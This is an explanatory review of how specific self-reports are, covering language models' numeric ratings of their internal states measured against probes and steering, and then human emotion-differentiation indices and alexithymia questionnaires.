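# Concept entanglement and the specificity of language models' self-reports

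## What it means for a self-report to be specific

A self-report is a person's or language model's answer to a question about its own state. Psychologists have used numeric self-reports for nearly a century, and researchers now also collect them from language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, for instance by asking a model to rate how happy it is. A self-report is specific to the degree that it changes with the state in question and not with other states.

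Someone might say "I feel bad" after an insult, while waiting for a biopsy result and after a funeral, even though they feel mostly anger the first time, fear the second and sadness the third. Psychologists call this low emotion differentiation and compute an index of it from repeated ratings. They also have questionnaires for alexithymia, a lasting difficulty in identifying and describing feelings. Language models can show a similar pattern in numerical ratings. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were, on a scale from 0 to 9, at every turn of 100 conversations. The ratings of happiness and focus were blurred, meaning that they rose and fell together more than the corresponding states measured inside the models. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.42, while the measured states correlated at −0.05 before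 the question and 0.16 after it.

"Internal state" here means a measurable condition of a model's internal activity that affects its behaviour. The term does not imply experience.

### Activations, probes, steering and ratings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, that the network revises layer by layer. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and some directions in that space track concepts that people can name. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current interest in these directions partly to older word models, in which "king" minus "queen" gave roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman", so that a single direction carried gender. Some concepts need more than one direction, such as the days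 of the week, which some models place on a circle. Researchers therefore have to test whether a model has a direction for sadness, for each model and each layer.

A probe is a direction that researchers fit to labelled examples. Martorell and Bianchi built theirs from answers to neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is. Each model answered the same questions when instructed to be sad and when instructed to be happy. They averaged the activations over each answer, then subtracted the mean for the sad answers from the mean for the happy ones. They divided each coordinate by its variance, so that a few noisy coordinates would not dominate, and scaled the result to length one. If v is this direction and h is the activation at some token, the probe's score is h · v. A high score means that the activation resembles those behind happy answers.

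Steering uses a direction to change the model's activations instead of reading them. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the change, and observes how the output changes. A probe on its own shows only that some pattern accompanies happy text, while steering tests whether that pattern affects the output. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the two answers in each pair in opposite directions, a separate model correctly picked the one steered to be, for example, happier or more focused in 63% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and the concept.

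The rating needs some care as well. A model does not produce a digit directly: it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one. Martorell and Bianchi read the probabilities of the ten digits and took their average, the expected digit:

r = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 9·p(9)

A model that puts 70% probability on 5 and 30% on 6 will usually write 5, but its expected digit is 5.3. In one conversation, about moving house with few possessions, LLaMA 3.1 8B wrote 5 and its expected digit was 5.29. The decimals are informative, since across the eight models the expected digit for happiness correlated at 0.44 with the happiness probe read just after the question, compared with 0.35 for the most probable digit and 0.31 for a digit drawn at random from the model's probabilities.

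### Convergent and discriminant validity

The standard way to test specificity comes from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with an independent measure of the same thing. It has discriminant validity if it does not agree too well with measures of different things. To test both, researchers measure several traits, each by at least two methods, and put the correlations in a table. The table below uses invented numbers for a person who rates three emotions while researchers measure each one another way.

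| | Measured anger | Measured fear | Measured sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rated anger** | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| **Rated fear** | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| **Rated sadness** | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The full table does not support the conclusion that this person reports emotions fairly well, although the diagonal (0.45, 0.42, 0.48) alone would suggest it. Rated anger follows measured sadness slightly better than it follows measured anger, and the problem is worse for rated fear. A single quantity, such as how unpleasant the moment is, could produce every number here if it drove all three ratings and also affected all three measurements. This is why each diagonal entry must exceed the other entries in its row and column. A large diagonal is not enough, because any error that the two methods share raises every correlation in the table, including those on the diagonal.

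Campbell and Fiske thought the requirement almost too obvious to state, but they showed that published data often failed it. In one of their examples, from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The correlations between the two measures of each trait ran from 0.10 to 0.16, and only the one for school drive was higher than its correlations with different traits measured by the other method. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, nearly as high as the ratings' reliabilities. Campbell and Fiske also required a rating to agree better with an independent measure of the same trait than with ratings of other traits by the same method, and these data failed that requirement too. Psychologists had known this pattern since 1920 as the halo effect,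 in which a general impression of a person influences every judgement about them.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the same tests to language models playing assigned characters, using several methods to measure six facets of personality. Different methods agreed about the same facet in 99% of 360 tests. This agreement was stronger than the correlations between different facets measured by different methods in 79% of the tests, and stronger than the correlations between different facets measured by the same method in 71%. The failures to distinguish between facets mostly involved particular facets, and creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the least distinct.

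A probe can supply the independent measure for reports about internal states, but it is only partly independent. A probe read at the token where the answer begins draws on the same computation that produces the rating. Martorell and Bianchi concede that it may pick up the number the model is about to give along with the state, and that their probes may track the emotion a text expresses more than any state separate from the conversation.

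### Where blurring can arise

Two self-reports can be correlated because the states they describe are correlated. A person may be both angry and sad after a quarrel, and accurate reports would then rise on both scales. A correlation between ratings is therefore not enough to show that the reports blur the two states together. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske also asked whether the pattern of correlations among traits stays the same from one method to another.

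The states may also differ while the process that forms the report can access only a mixture of them, such as overall pleasantness. Or the distinction may be lost in the answer itself. A person may be able to tell two feelings apart but have only one word for both, or may circle the middle of every scale out of habit. A model may put nearly all its probability on the rating 7 whatever the question.

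Researchers can check whether the states overlap by measuring them without asking the model. They can check whether the answer loses information by changing its format or by reading the expected digit. The model's access to its states is harder to isolate because nobody observes it directly, so researchers tend to infer a problem with access by ruling out the other explanations.

Steering a language model can change how it describes its appetite for risk without changing the risks it takes. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models along directions built in different ways, then gave them personality and risk questionnaires and, separately, two gambling-like tasks. Directions built from descriptions of risk-loving or adventurous people shifted questionnaire answers beyond the range of random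 directions in 31 of 40 tests, but shifted behaviour in none of 40. Directions built from the models' own choices in the tasks shifted behaviour in all 16 tests, but self-report only weakly. The result is weaker as evidence about a general disposition to take risks, because directions built from choices in one task kept only 7% of their effect in the other and may reflect a way of playing one game.

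### Three measures of entanglement

Entanglement is overlap between the representations of two concepts. *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a paper on concept directions in image models, raises the practical concern that if two concepts are entangled, a measurement of the model's sensitivity to one will also include its sensitivity to the other, with no sign that it does. Researchers measure the overlap by the angle between directions, the correlation of scores, and the effects of steering.

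Researchers usually give the angle as a cosine, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Among Martorell and Bianchi's four probes, the cosines ranged from −0.45 to 0.54. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even two random directions are nearly perpendicular, as Lee and colleagues point out, so a value near zero is weak evidence that a model keeps two concepts apart. The value also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026), a study of steering several attributes at once, found pairs of directions that were nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

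The correlation of scores asks instead whether two probes rise and fall together over some set of texts. For directions u and v it equals

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in those texts. This reduces to the cosine only if the activations vary equally, and independently, in every direction, which real activations do not. Perpendicular probes can therefore give correlated scores, if happy conversations also tend to be interesting ones. The correlation can also change while the directions stay fixed. Martorell and Bianchi's happiness and interest scores correlated at 0.52 over the models' ordinary responses and at 0.28 just after a rating question, with the same probes.

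Steering is a causal test of whether pushing along one concept's direction also changes another concept. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality directions, reports a cosine of 0.60 between the directions for "nervous" and "careless", yet steering along "nervous" raised nervousness much more than carelessness. Conversely, two directions may be perpendicular where the experimenter adds them and still feed into the same processing in later layers. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore use separate interventions to test for overlap between directions and for dependence during the computation.

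There is a mathematical reason not to expect agreement. A probe and a steering vector are both lists of numbers of the same length, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that they are different kinds of object and respond differently to a change of coordinates. If the first axis is stretched threefold, the perpendicular steering vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Probes with the same starting values must shrink along that axis to keep their scores unchanged, so their cosine becomes −0.8, even though the model's behaviour may not have changed. Inside the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, such stretching can leave the network's output unchanged, so angles there are weak evidence about the model. The same symmetry does not make angles uninformative in the residual stream,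 the running total to which each layer adds its result and from which Martorell and Bianchi read their probes.

The gap between reading and writing also appears in practice. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) steered two versions of a reasoning model along directions for 53 concepts, then had the unsteered model reread the resulting text and measured each concept again. In the larger version, 48 of the 53 directions moved their own concept the intended way, compared with 36 in the smaller version. If a direction sometimes fails to move its own concept, its failure to move a neighbouring concept is weak evidence that the two are separate.

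### The causal criterion for introspection

Specificity is a different test from the one in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025), which calls a model's report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. When asked to write a poem about elephants and describe its process, Google's Gemini said it had brainstormed, revised and read the lines aloud several times. This report fails the test because Gemini cannot read aloud, and its account most likely imitates what human writers say. Gemini was also asked to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is, was high or low. At a low setting it wrote a flat factual sentence and answered "low", and at a high setting it wrote something wild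 and answered "high". This report passes because the setting affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer.

A report can meet the criterion and still be unspecific. Suppose the person from the opening example rates their anger at 7 after the insult. The rating is accurate, and anger caused it. But the same person might also have rated their anger at 7 in the hospital waiting room, where the cause was fear. Requiring accuracy on all such occasions would tighten the criterion, but that amounts to adding discriminant validity to it.

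The focus ratings of LLaMA 3.2 3B, one of the smaller models that Martorell and Bianchi studied, come close to a real case of self-reports that are causally linked to a state but not specific to it. Steering the model from distracted towards focused raised its focus rating by about 2.8 points out of 9, while none of 20 random directions moved the rating by more than 0.7, which is good evidence of a causal link. Without steering, though, the focus rating had almost no association with the focus probe (0.03 standard deviations of rating for each standard deviation of probe score) and a strong one with the happiness probe (0.67). The steering test covered only the direction that matched each question. A causal test of specificity would also steer the model along the happiness direction and ask it to rate its focus.

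Some philosophers find the causal criterion too generous for other reasons. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that the model infers the temperature answer from visible text, and that the same inference would work just as well for another system. Zakharova adds that many systems that plainly do not introspect monitor their own states in this way. On this view, introspection also requires a lasting subject that has those states, and current models have none. Comșa and Shanahan chose the phrase "internal states" over "mental states" so that their definition would not imply consciousness. Neither a causal link nor the expected pattern of correlations can settle whether models have experiences, and Martorell and Bianchi take no position on that question.

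## Measuring emotion differentiation from repeated ratings

Emotion differentiation, or emotional granularity, is how distinctly a person reports emotions of the same valence over time. Psychologists usually measure it by collecting many ratings of several emotions and calculating how closely the ratings rise and fall together, rather than by asking people how well they tell their feelings apart. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and a 2001 paper she wrote with Gross, Christensen and Benvenuto, *Knowing what you're feeling and knowing what to do about it*. *Emotion Differentiation and Youth Mental Health* (Nook, 2021) describes the early method, in which participants rated their emotions on five-point scales at the end of each day and researchers averaged the correlations between all pairs of emotions. Someone who thinks of feelings only as good or bad will rate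 fear, anger and sadness high on a bad day and all three lower on a better one. Those ratings are highly correlated, so high correlations indicate low differentiation.

### Experience sampling

Most later studies use experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people several times a day to rate what they feel at that moment or have felt since the last prompt. *Momentary Emotion Differentiation* (Erbas, Kalokerinos and colleagues) prompted 200 Belgian students ten times a day for a week. The students used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate five negative emotions (angry, sad, anxious, depressed, lonely) and three positive ones (relaxed, happy, cheerful), and they answered 87% of the prompts. Some other studies used fewer daily prompts over more days. *Examining specific emotion dynamics in daily life in male adolescents* (Cauzo, Constanty and colleagues, 2026) sent 62 boys four prompts a day over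 nine weekdays and asked them about six emotions. *Executive Functions and Emotional Granularity* (Schmitt, Karbach and colleagues, 2025) sent five prompts a day for 14 days and covered 27 emotions.

Ratings made on the spot depend less on memory than a questionnaire about one's feelings in general. But everyone rates a different set of events, which can make scores hard to compare between people, as Tan, Wachsmuth and Tugade (2022) point out in *Emotional Nuance*. Nook gives the example of people who avoid whatever frightens them and so may have no fear to report during the study, although frightening situations might be the most informative.

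### The intraclass correlation

Researchers now usually replace the average of pairwise correlations with an intraclass correlation (ICC), a statistic of how consistently several ratings rise and fall together. The common version, ICC(3,k), treats the k emotions on the list as a fixed set. It comes from an analysis of variance of one person's ratings:

ICC(3,k) = (MS between occasions − MS error) / MS between occasions

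MS stands for mean square, a measure of variation. The mean square between occasions is large if the person's average rating varies a lot from one occasion to the next. The error mean square is large if the person's ratings of different emotions don't rise and fall together across occasions. The table gives invented ratings for two people on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Occasion | A: anger | A: sadness | A: fear | A: average | B: anger | B: sadness | B: fear | B: average |
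|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |

Every emotion averages 3 for both people. For person A, the squared distances of the four occasion averages from 3 add up to 9.11. Multiplying by the number of emotions (3) and dividing by the number of occasions minus one (also 3) gives a mean square between occasions of 9.11. The error mean square is based on the distance between each rating and the average for its occasion. If the emotions had different averages, those differences would be subtracted first. The twelve squared distances add up to 2.67, and dividing by 6, the product of occasions minus one (3) and emotions minus one (2), gives 0.44. The ICC is (9.11 − 0.44) / 9.11 = 0.95. For person B, the mean squares are 4.89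 and 2.89, and the ICC is 0.41. The older index, the average pairwise correlation, also ranks A above B, at 0.87 and 0.16.

A's ratings show little more than how bad each occasion was. B reports anger on the first occasion, sadness on the second, mostly fear on the third, and all three emotions on the fourth.

The ICC uses ratings alone, though, so it cannot show whether A's reports fail to distinguish between separate feelings or A's feelings really did rise and fall together. Researchers would need the second method of measurement that Campbell and Fiske called for to determine which is true.

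### Preparing and comparing scores

ICCs cluster near 1, so researchers usually apply the Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + ICC) / (1 − ICC)), which stretches the upper end of the scale and brings the scores closer to a normal distribution. They then reverse the sign so that higher numbers mean more differentiation. A's score becomes −1.84 and B's −0.43.

The formula gives a negative ICC if the error mean square is larger than the mean square between occasions, as happens when one emotion tends to rise while another falls. By the logic of the index, such a person differentiates very well, but researchers generally treat negative values as uninterpretable and drop them. For this reason, Erbas and colleagues excluded five of their 200 students from the analysis of negative emotions and nine from the analysis of positive emotions. Schmitt and colleagues, who used a longer list of emotions,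 had no negative values.

They also calculate separate indices for positive and negative emotions, because a combined index would mostly reflect the ability to tell joy from grief, which almost everyone has. The two indices are only weakly related in most samples, according to Erbas and colleagues, so differentiation may not be one general ability.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the ICC rises with the number of emotions on the list. If the emotions have equal variances and an average correlation of 0.3, the ICC is 0.56 for three emotions and 0.87 for fifteen. Schmitt and colleagues used 15 negative emotions, including close synonyms such as "sad" and "downhearted". Their average score of −1.28 corresponds to an ICC of about 0.86, but this is not evidence that their participants differentiated worse than person B. Some researchers, including Cauzo and colleagues,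 use an "agreement" version of the ICC, which also counts lasting differences between emotions as differentiation, such as when a person is always more anxious than angry.

The same score can also come from different ways of feeling or reporting. In a study that Nook reviews, 143 people aged 5 to 25 rated how angry, sad, disgusted, scared and upset they felt about each of 20 unpleasant pictures. Differentiation fell from childhood to about age 15 and then rose. Young children had high scores largely because they tended to report one emotion at a time, while adults could report several at once and still vary the mixture from picture to picture.

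### Scores for single moments

An ICC needs many occasions, so it cannot show whether someone differentiates less on a stressful afternoon. Erbas and colleagues derived an index for single moments from it:

ED = −(sum of the deviations)² / (sum of the variances)

Each deviation is the person's rating of an emotion at that moment minus their average for that emotion, and each variance is calculated from their ratings of one emotion over the whole study. On B's third occasion, the deviations are −1, 0 and +2, which add up to 1, and the index is −0.09, close to the maximum of zero. On the fourth, they are +2, +1 and +2, which add up to 5, and the index is −2.34. When averaged over each person's occasions, with a small correction for the number of occasions, the index ranks people in exactly the same order as the ICC.

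The index's weakness is that it depends only on the sum of the deviations. In effect, it is the squared distance between the person's average rating at that moment and their usual level. A's first occasion, when almost nothing was wrong, and A's fourth, when everything was wrong, therefore both score −2.5. A mildly bad moment also scores the same whether the person reports a burst of anger or a little of every emotion, if the ratings add up to the same total. Erbas and colleagues note that this gives the index a U-shaped relation with average emotion. They add that one arm of the U dominates for negative emotions, which are usually near zero with occasional peaks.

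This makes some findings hard to interpret. Using the index, Cauzo and colleagues found that the boys differentiated negative emotions better in places such as restaurants and shops than in familiar places such as home or school. But the boys also felt less negative emotion there, averaging 14.6 out of 100 compared with 18.1 in familiar places, so the two results may largely reflect the same difference.

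### Separating sources of variation

Lane and Trull (2022), in *Operationalizing undifferentiated affect*, took a different approach, based on generalizability theory, which divides the variation in ratings among all the sources that a study's design can distinguish. Their participants were 131 psychiatric outpatients with borderline personality disorder or depression, who answered six prompts a day for about 28 days. They rated 17 negative items from three scales (fear, hostility and sadness). Besides differences between items and between occasions, the full model accounted for differences between scales and between days, and for combinations of these, such as hostility being lower at weekends. A score of 1 means no differentiation. The average score was 0.71 by what Lane and Trull call the conventional method and 0.55 by the full model, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81.

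Lane and Trull conclude that conventional scores exaggerate how undifferentiated people are. However, their formulas measure something slightly different from the ICC in the worked example. The differentiation term in their formulas captures a person's lasting differences between items or scales, such as being more sad than hostile throughout the month. Being angry on Monday and sad on Tuesday adds nothing to that term. The simpler of the two formulas would score both A and B as completely undifferentiated, because each of their emotions averages 3.

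This probably explains why Lane and Trull found a correlation of only 0.04 between their conventional score and each person's average on the momentary index of Erbas and colleagues. An average that ranks people just as ICC(3,k) does should agree closely with any score that measures the same thing. Lane and Trull attribute the disagreement to sources of variation that the other methods ignore and to the treatment of prompts at which all the ratings were the same.

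They also propose a score for single moments, which compares the differences between scales with the differences among items of the same scale. It requires several items per emotion, but it can detect a moment of pure anger, when all the hostility items are rated high and all the others low.

The score is undefined if all the ratings are identical, which happened at 18.8% of prompts. In 97% of those cases the person had answered "very slightly or not at all" to every negative item. Such answers could mean that the person did not distinguish between the emotions, or that they felt none of them and reported this precisely. When Lane and Trull counted all identical ratings as undifferentiated, the momentary scores, averaged for each person, correlated at 0.73 with the conventional scores. When they counted the "not at all" answers as fully differentiated, the correlation fell to 0.03, but the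 association between low differentiation and impulsive behaviour rose from a standardised coefficient of 0.16, which was not significant, to 0.30. The problem is likely to be worse in healthy people, who more often have no negative emotion to report.

### What the scores predict

Erbas and colleagues list studies in which people with low differentiation of negative emotions drank more under stress and responded more aggressively to anger. Other studies they list found low differentiation in groups with major depression, social anxiety disorder or borderline personality disorder. The usual explanation is that people can learn from a specific feeling what is wrong and what might help. The 2001 paper by Barrett and co-authors linked high differentiation to greater use of strategies for regulating emotion. Kalokerinos, Erbas and colleagues refine this finding in *Differentiate to regulate*. In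 their two experience-sampling studies, people with low differentiation chose much the same strategies as others but used them less effectively.

Lane and Trull describe two meta-analyses of emotion differentiation. One found mostly small or non-significant relations with well-being, and the other found small but reliable relations with harmful behaviours such as binge drinking and self-injury. The second pooled 17 studies and found an average correlation of −0.15 between these behaviours and differentiation of negative emotions, which corresponds to about 2% of the variance. The correlation was nearly the same in clinical and non-clinical samples.

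The evidence is less consistent in adolescents. Of the ten tests Nook counts of whether differentiation is related to mental health problems, four were significant, all for negative emotions. In a study of 233 adolescents, stressful events predicted depression a year and a half later only in those who differentiated poorly, even after controlling for earlier depression. A study of 30 girls found a similar pattern over one year, but a study of 401 adolescents did not.

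Dejonckheere and colleagues raised the most serious challenge in 2019, arguing that many measures of how emotions change over time add little information beyond a person's average emotion and its variability. Nook reports that in their data from 1,777 people, differentiation explained 4% of the variance in well-being on its own. When the analysis included average negative emotion, differentiation explained 0.5%, and its relation with depressive symptoms was no longer significant. People who feel worse also give more uniform ratings, which could account for most of what the index predicts.

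Nook points out that average negative emotion may be a consequence of low differentiation. A person who feels intensely angry, and does not distinguish anger from sadness and fear, may rate sadness and fear as high as anger. Their average then rises because they differentiate poorly, and controlling for the average removes part of the effect under study. Correlations at one point in time cannot show which account is correct. In the meta-analysis of 17 studies, the association with harmful behaviours also remained significant after adjustment for negative emotion, though it fell to −0.09.

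Erbas and colleagues tested their momentary index against the standard Dejonckheere and colleagues proposed. After adjustment for the mean and standard deviation of negative emotions at each moment, better differentiation still went with higher self-esteem in one sample and more emotion-focused coping in the other. The relation with stress disappeared, and the relation with rumination became positive in one sample but stayed negative in the other. These results only weakly answer the challenge, because the index is a squared version of the momentary average and can improve the prediction simply because the relation between average emotion and self-esteem is curved. The ordinary ICC for negative emotions, which does not have this problem, predicted none of the momentary outcomes in either sample after the same adjustment.

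How "not at all" answers are scored may also explain why low differentiation often seems harmful only in people with strong negative emotions. Lane and Trull found this pattern for impulsive behaviour with the conventional score, but it was no longer significant when they counted these answers as differentiated. Calm people may look undifferentiated only because they have little to report.

### Is differentiation a skill?

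Researchers often describe differentiation as a skill in applying emotion concepts to one's own state. On that view, it should depend on executive functions, which people use to hold information in mind, suppress habitual responses and switch between rules. People would need these functions to weigh bodily and situational cues, and to reject "bad" in favour of a more exact word. An unpublished study by Barrett and colleagues found that people with a larger working memory differentiated negative emotions better.

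Schmitt and colleagues tested the prediction in 371 people, 218 of whom had chronic pain. Participants completed six tasks, such as recalling the order of a series of animal pictures or discovering a hidden rule for sorting cards, and then rated their emotions for two weeks. A common factor behind the six tasks correlated at −0.03 with differentiation of both negative and positive emotions. The data favoured a correlation below 0.20 over one of 0.20 or more by a factor of over 100, but did not rule out a very small positive correlation. The result was the same after adjusting for average emotion, and whether the index compared different kinds of emotion, such as sadness and shame, or near-synonyms within one kind. Either differentiation does not depend much on the abilities these tasks measure, or the ICC is a poor measure of differentiation skill.

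A high ICC may reflect low effort more than a poor ability to tell emotions apart. A tired or depressed participant who gives every item the same number will have a high ICC however distinct their feelings are, and Nook warns that this could produce part of the association between high ICCs and depression. Schmitt and colleagues tried to limit the problem by removing 558 surveys that participants had completed implausibly fast or with contradictory answers.

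Differentiation also changes while researchers measure it. Hoemann, Barrett and Quigley (2021), in *Emotional Granularity Increases With Intensive Ambulatory Assessment*, followed 50 healthy adults for about 14 days. Participants wore heart monitors, and most prompts came when their heart rate changed while they were sitting or standing still. They answered about nine prompts a day and each evening rated how strongly they had felt 18 emotions at each of those moments. Hoemann and colleagues calculated an ICC for each day and fitted a line to each person's daily scores. Differentiation rose on average, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.50 for positive emotions and 0.32 for negative ones. An earlier study of depressed people also found increases, but the increase for positive emotions was not significant.

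People may learn to distinguish their feelings by attending to them every day, and many participants said they had become more aware of their emotions. But the study had no control group that rated emotions only at the beginning and end. Participants may equally have changed how they used the scales, or settled into a routine in which their emotions varied less together. Practice alone also doesn't easily explain why participants who answered more prompts per day improved more in differentiating positive emotions but less in differentiating negative ones. Whatever the cause, a score from two weeks of ratings partly reflects the measurement itself, so studies of different lengths may not yield comparable scores.

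Some evidence suggests that training can improve emotion differentiation. *From Knowledge to Differentiation* reports that an intervention to increase people's knowledge of emotions also increased their differentiation of negative ones. Tan and colleagues found that participants differentiated negative emotions better after a mindfulness course, but the study had no control group, and the improvement was not significant after adjusting for negative emotion. Differentiation of positive emotions did not improve until four months later, but that improvement remained significant after adjusting for positive emotion.

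### Standard situations, free descriptions and text

One way to make scores comparable is to give everyone the same situations. The study of 5- to 25-year-olds did this with pictures. Tan and colleagues describe a scale for positive emotions in which people imagine eight situations, each designed to evoke a particular emotion such as pride, gratitude or awe, and rate all eight emotions for each situation. The score is again the average correlation between emotions. These methods don't rely on the events of a person's week, but an imagined success may not evoke the feelings that a real one would.

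Researchers can also let people describe their feelings in their own words. Nook cites two studies in which researchers coded how specific those words were, from "bad" or "unpleasant" to "frustrated" or "disappointed". The coded specificity was unrelated to the ICC and predicted other outcomes less well, although it seems closer to the everyday meaning of differentiation than a correlation between slider ratings does. By Campbell and Fiske's standard this is a failure of convergent validity, so at least one of the two methods does not measure the ability to identify emotions. A person may use precise words for feelings but raise and lower all their ratings together, or use general words but rate each emotion differently.

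In *Emotion Granularity from Text*, Vishnubhotla, Teodorescu and colleagues (2024) applied the logic of the ICC to social media posts. They used a list of nearly 10,000 English words, scored for how strongly they express emotions such as anger, fear, sadness and disgust, and averaged the scores of the words in each post. This gave each user a series of scores for each emotion. They measured differentiation as the correlation between two of these series, with its sign reversed. They excluded words that counted towards both emotions in a pair, since these would have raised the correlation automatically.

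Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly compared about 6,000 Twitter users in a control group with about 19,000 who had disclosed one of eight diagnoses, including depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. Users with seven of the eight diagnoses showed lower differentiation of negative emotions than the control group. The exception was major depressive disorder, which had only 219 users, although the larger group who reported "depression" did show the difference. The researchers also checked whether users with a diagnosis simply used vaguer language, and found no difference in how specific their nouns and verbs were. Some of the differences in emotion differentiation disappeared when they scored stretches of 100 or 500 words instead of single posts.

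Posting habits could still affect the measure. Someone who alternates between one-word replies and long complaints will tend to use words for several emotions in the same long posts, whatever they feel. A post may also describe the emotions of a film character or a friend instead of the writer's own. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore offer the measure as an indicator for groups and do not use it to identify which individuals have a diagnosis.

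## Measuring alexithymia with questionnaires, interviews and tests

Alexithymia is a lasting difficulty in identifying and describing feelings, along with a habit of attending more to external events than to inner experience. Psychologists treat it as a personality trait that everyone has to some degree. They usually measure it by asking people directly whether they confuse their feelings, instead of inferring this from repeated ratings.

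The psychiatrist Peter Sifneos coined the word "alexithymia" in the early 1970s from Greek roots meaning "no words for emotions". He and his colleague John Nemiah had noticed that many patients with psychosomatic illnesses could not describe their feelings or tell them apart. These patients also seemed to have few fantasies and talked mostly about the people, objects and events around them. *What do alexithymia items measure?* lists four features that most current definitions share: difficulty identifying feelings and distinguishing them from bodily sensations, difficulty describing feelings to others, a sparse imagination, and externally oriented thinking. *Cognitive-Emotional Processing in Alexithymia* illustrates them with Chris, a civil engineer with high blood pressure and a long history of irritable bowel syndrome. He attributes these problems to the weather, diet or work, and is sometimes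 close to tears without being able to explain why.

### The Toronto Alexithymia Scale

Most studies use the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale (TAS-20). Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, and researchers reverse the scores of five items before adding up all 20, so totals run from 20 to 100. *Mental Imagery in the Relationship between Alexithymia and Parental Psychological Control* takes a total of 61 or more to suggest alexithymia, 52 to 60 to suggest possible alexithymia, and 51 or less to suggest its absence.

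The table shows the three subscales, with results from 681 US adults in *Discriminant Validity of the 20-Item Toronto Alexithymia Scale* (Bagby, Mortezaei and colleagues, 2026). Cronbach's alpha measures reliability and is high when answers to a scale's items correlate with one another. The last column gives each subscale's correlation with a questionnaire about symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress over the past week.

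| Subscale | Items | Example | Alpha | Correlation with distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty identifying feelings | 7 | "When I am upset, I don't know if I am sad, frightened, or angry" | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Difficulty describing feelings | 5 | "It is difficult for me to find the right words for my feelings" | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Externally oriented thinking | 8 | "I prefer to watch 'light' entertainment shows rather than psychological dramas" | 0.64 | 0.18 |
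| Total | 20 | | 0.90 | 0.57 |

The subscale for externally oriented thinking is the weak part of the scale. Díaz and Prinz (2023), in *The role of emotional awareness in evaluative judgment*, found even lower alphas for it, 0.61 and 0.52 in two samples. The subscale's items correlated with one another at only 0.18 on average in the US sample, compared with 0.59 for difficulty identifying feelings. Bagby and colleagues attribute this to the subscale's broad content, which covers both a practical style of thinking and a lack of interest in emotions. Some items may have little to do with either. One is about preferring light entertainment, which people do for many reasons, and the eight factors that Díaz and Prinz extracted from all the questionnaires together explained only 12% of the variance in answers to it.

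The scale also leaves out imagination. An earlier 26-item version included items about daydreaming, but according to *Importance of considering interoceptive abilities in alexithymia assessment*, the developers dropped them because they correlated weakly with the total score and negatively with difficulty identifying feelings. The developers recommend using only the total score, but the first subscale is the most relevant to whether people can tell their feelings apart, and a person can have a fairly high total without scoring high on it.

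### The Perth and Bermond-Vorst questionnaires

The Perth Alexithymia Questionnaire (PAQ) has 24 items, which respondents rate from 1 to 7. It has four-item subscales for identifying negative feelings, identifying positive feelings, describing negative feelings and describing positive feelings. The other eight items measure externally oriented thinking, which the PAQ defines more narrowly than the Toronto scale does, as a lack of attention to one's emotions. This subscale had an alpha of 0.92 in the US sample. Bagby and colleagues consider the PAQ's reliabilities too high, because the items within each four-item subscale correlate at 0.73 or more on average and may be rewordings of nearly the same question.

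Separate subscales for positive and negative feelings would be useful if many people had trouble with only one kind. In the US sample, a single factor accounted for most of the variation in all four subscales, but indices of positive and negative emotion differentiation are only weakly related in most samples. People may have one general opinion of how well they know their feelings, even if their ratings distinguish one kind of emotion better than the other.

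The Bermond-Vorst Alexithymia Questionnaire (BVAQ) has 40 items and five subscales. Three cover identifying, describing and analysing feelings. The other two cover fantasising, which the Toronto scale dropped, and "emotionalising", meaning how readily events arouse emotion in a person. The emotionalising subscale helps to distinguish people who have strong feelings they cannot name from people who feel little.

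### Reporting a difficulty one may not notice

In all three questionnaires, people who may be poor at observing their feelings rate their own ability to do so. *The Relationship Between Alexithymia and Emotional Awareness* (Maroti, Lilliengren and Bileviciute-Ljungar, 2018) reports an objection by Lundh and colleagues that such scores measure people's beliefs about their emotional awareness rather than the awareness itself.

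To agree with the statement "I have feelings that I can't quite identify", a person has to notice both a feeling and their failure to identify it. Someone who attributes a racing heart to too much coffee has no unidentified feeling to report and may sincerely disagree. Someone else may agree because they pay close attention to their emotions and often find them mixed.

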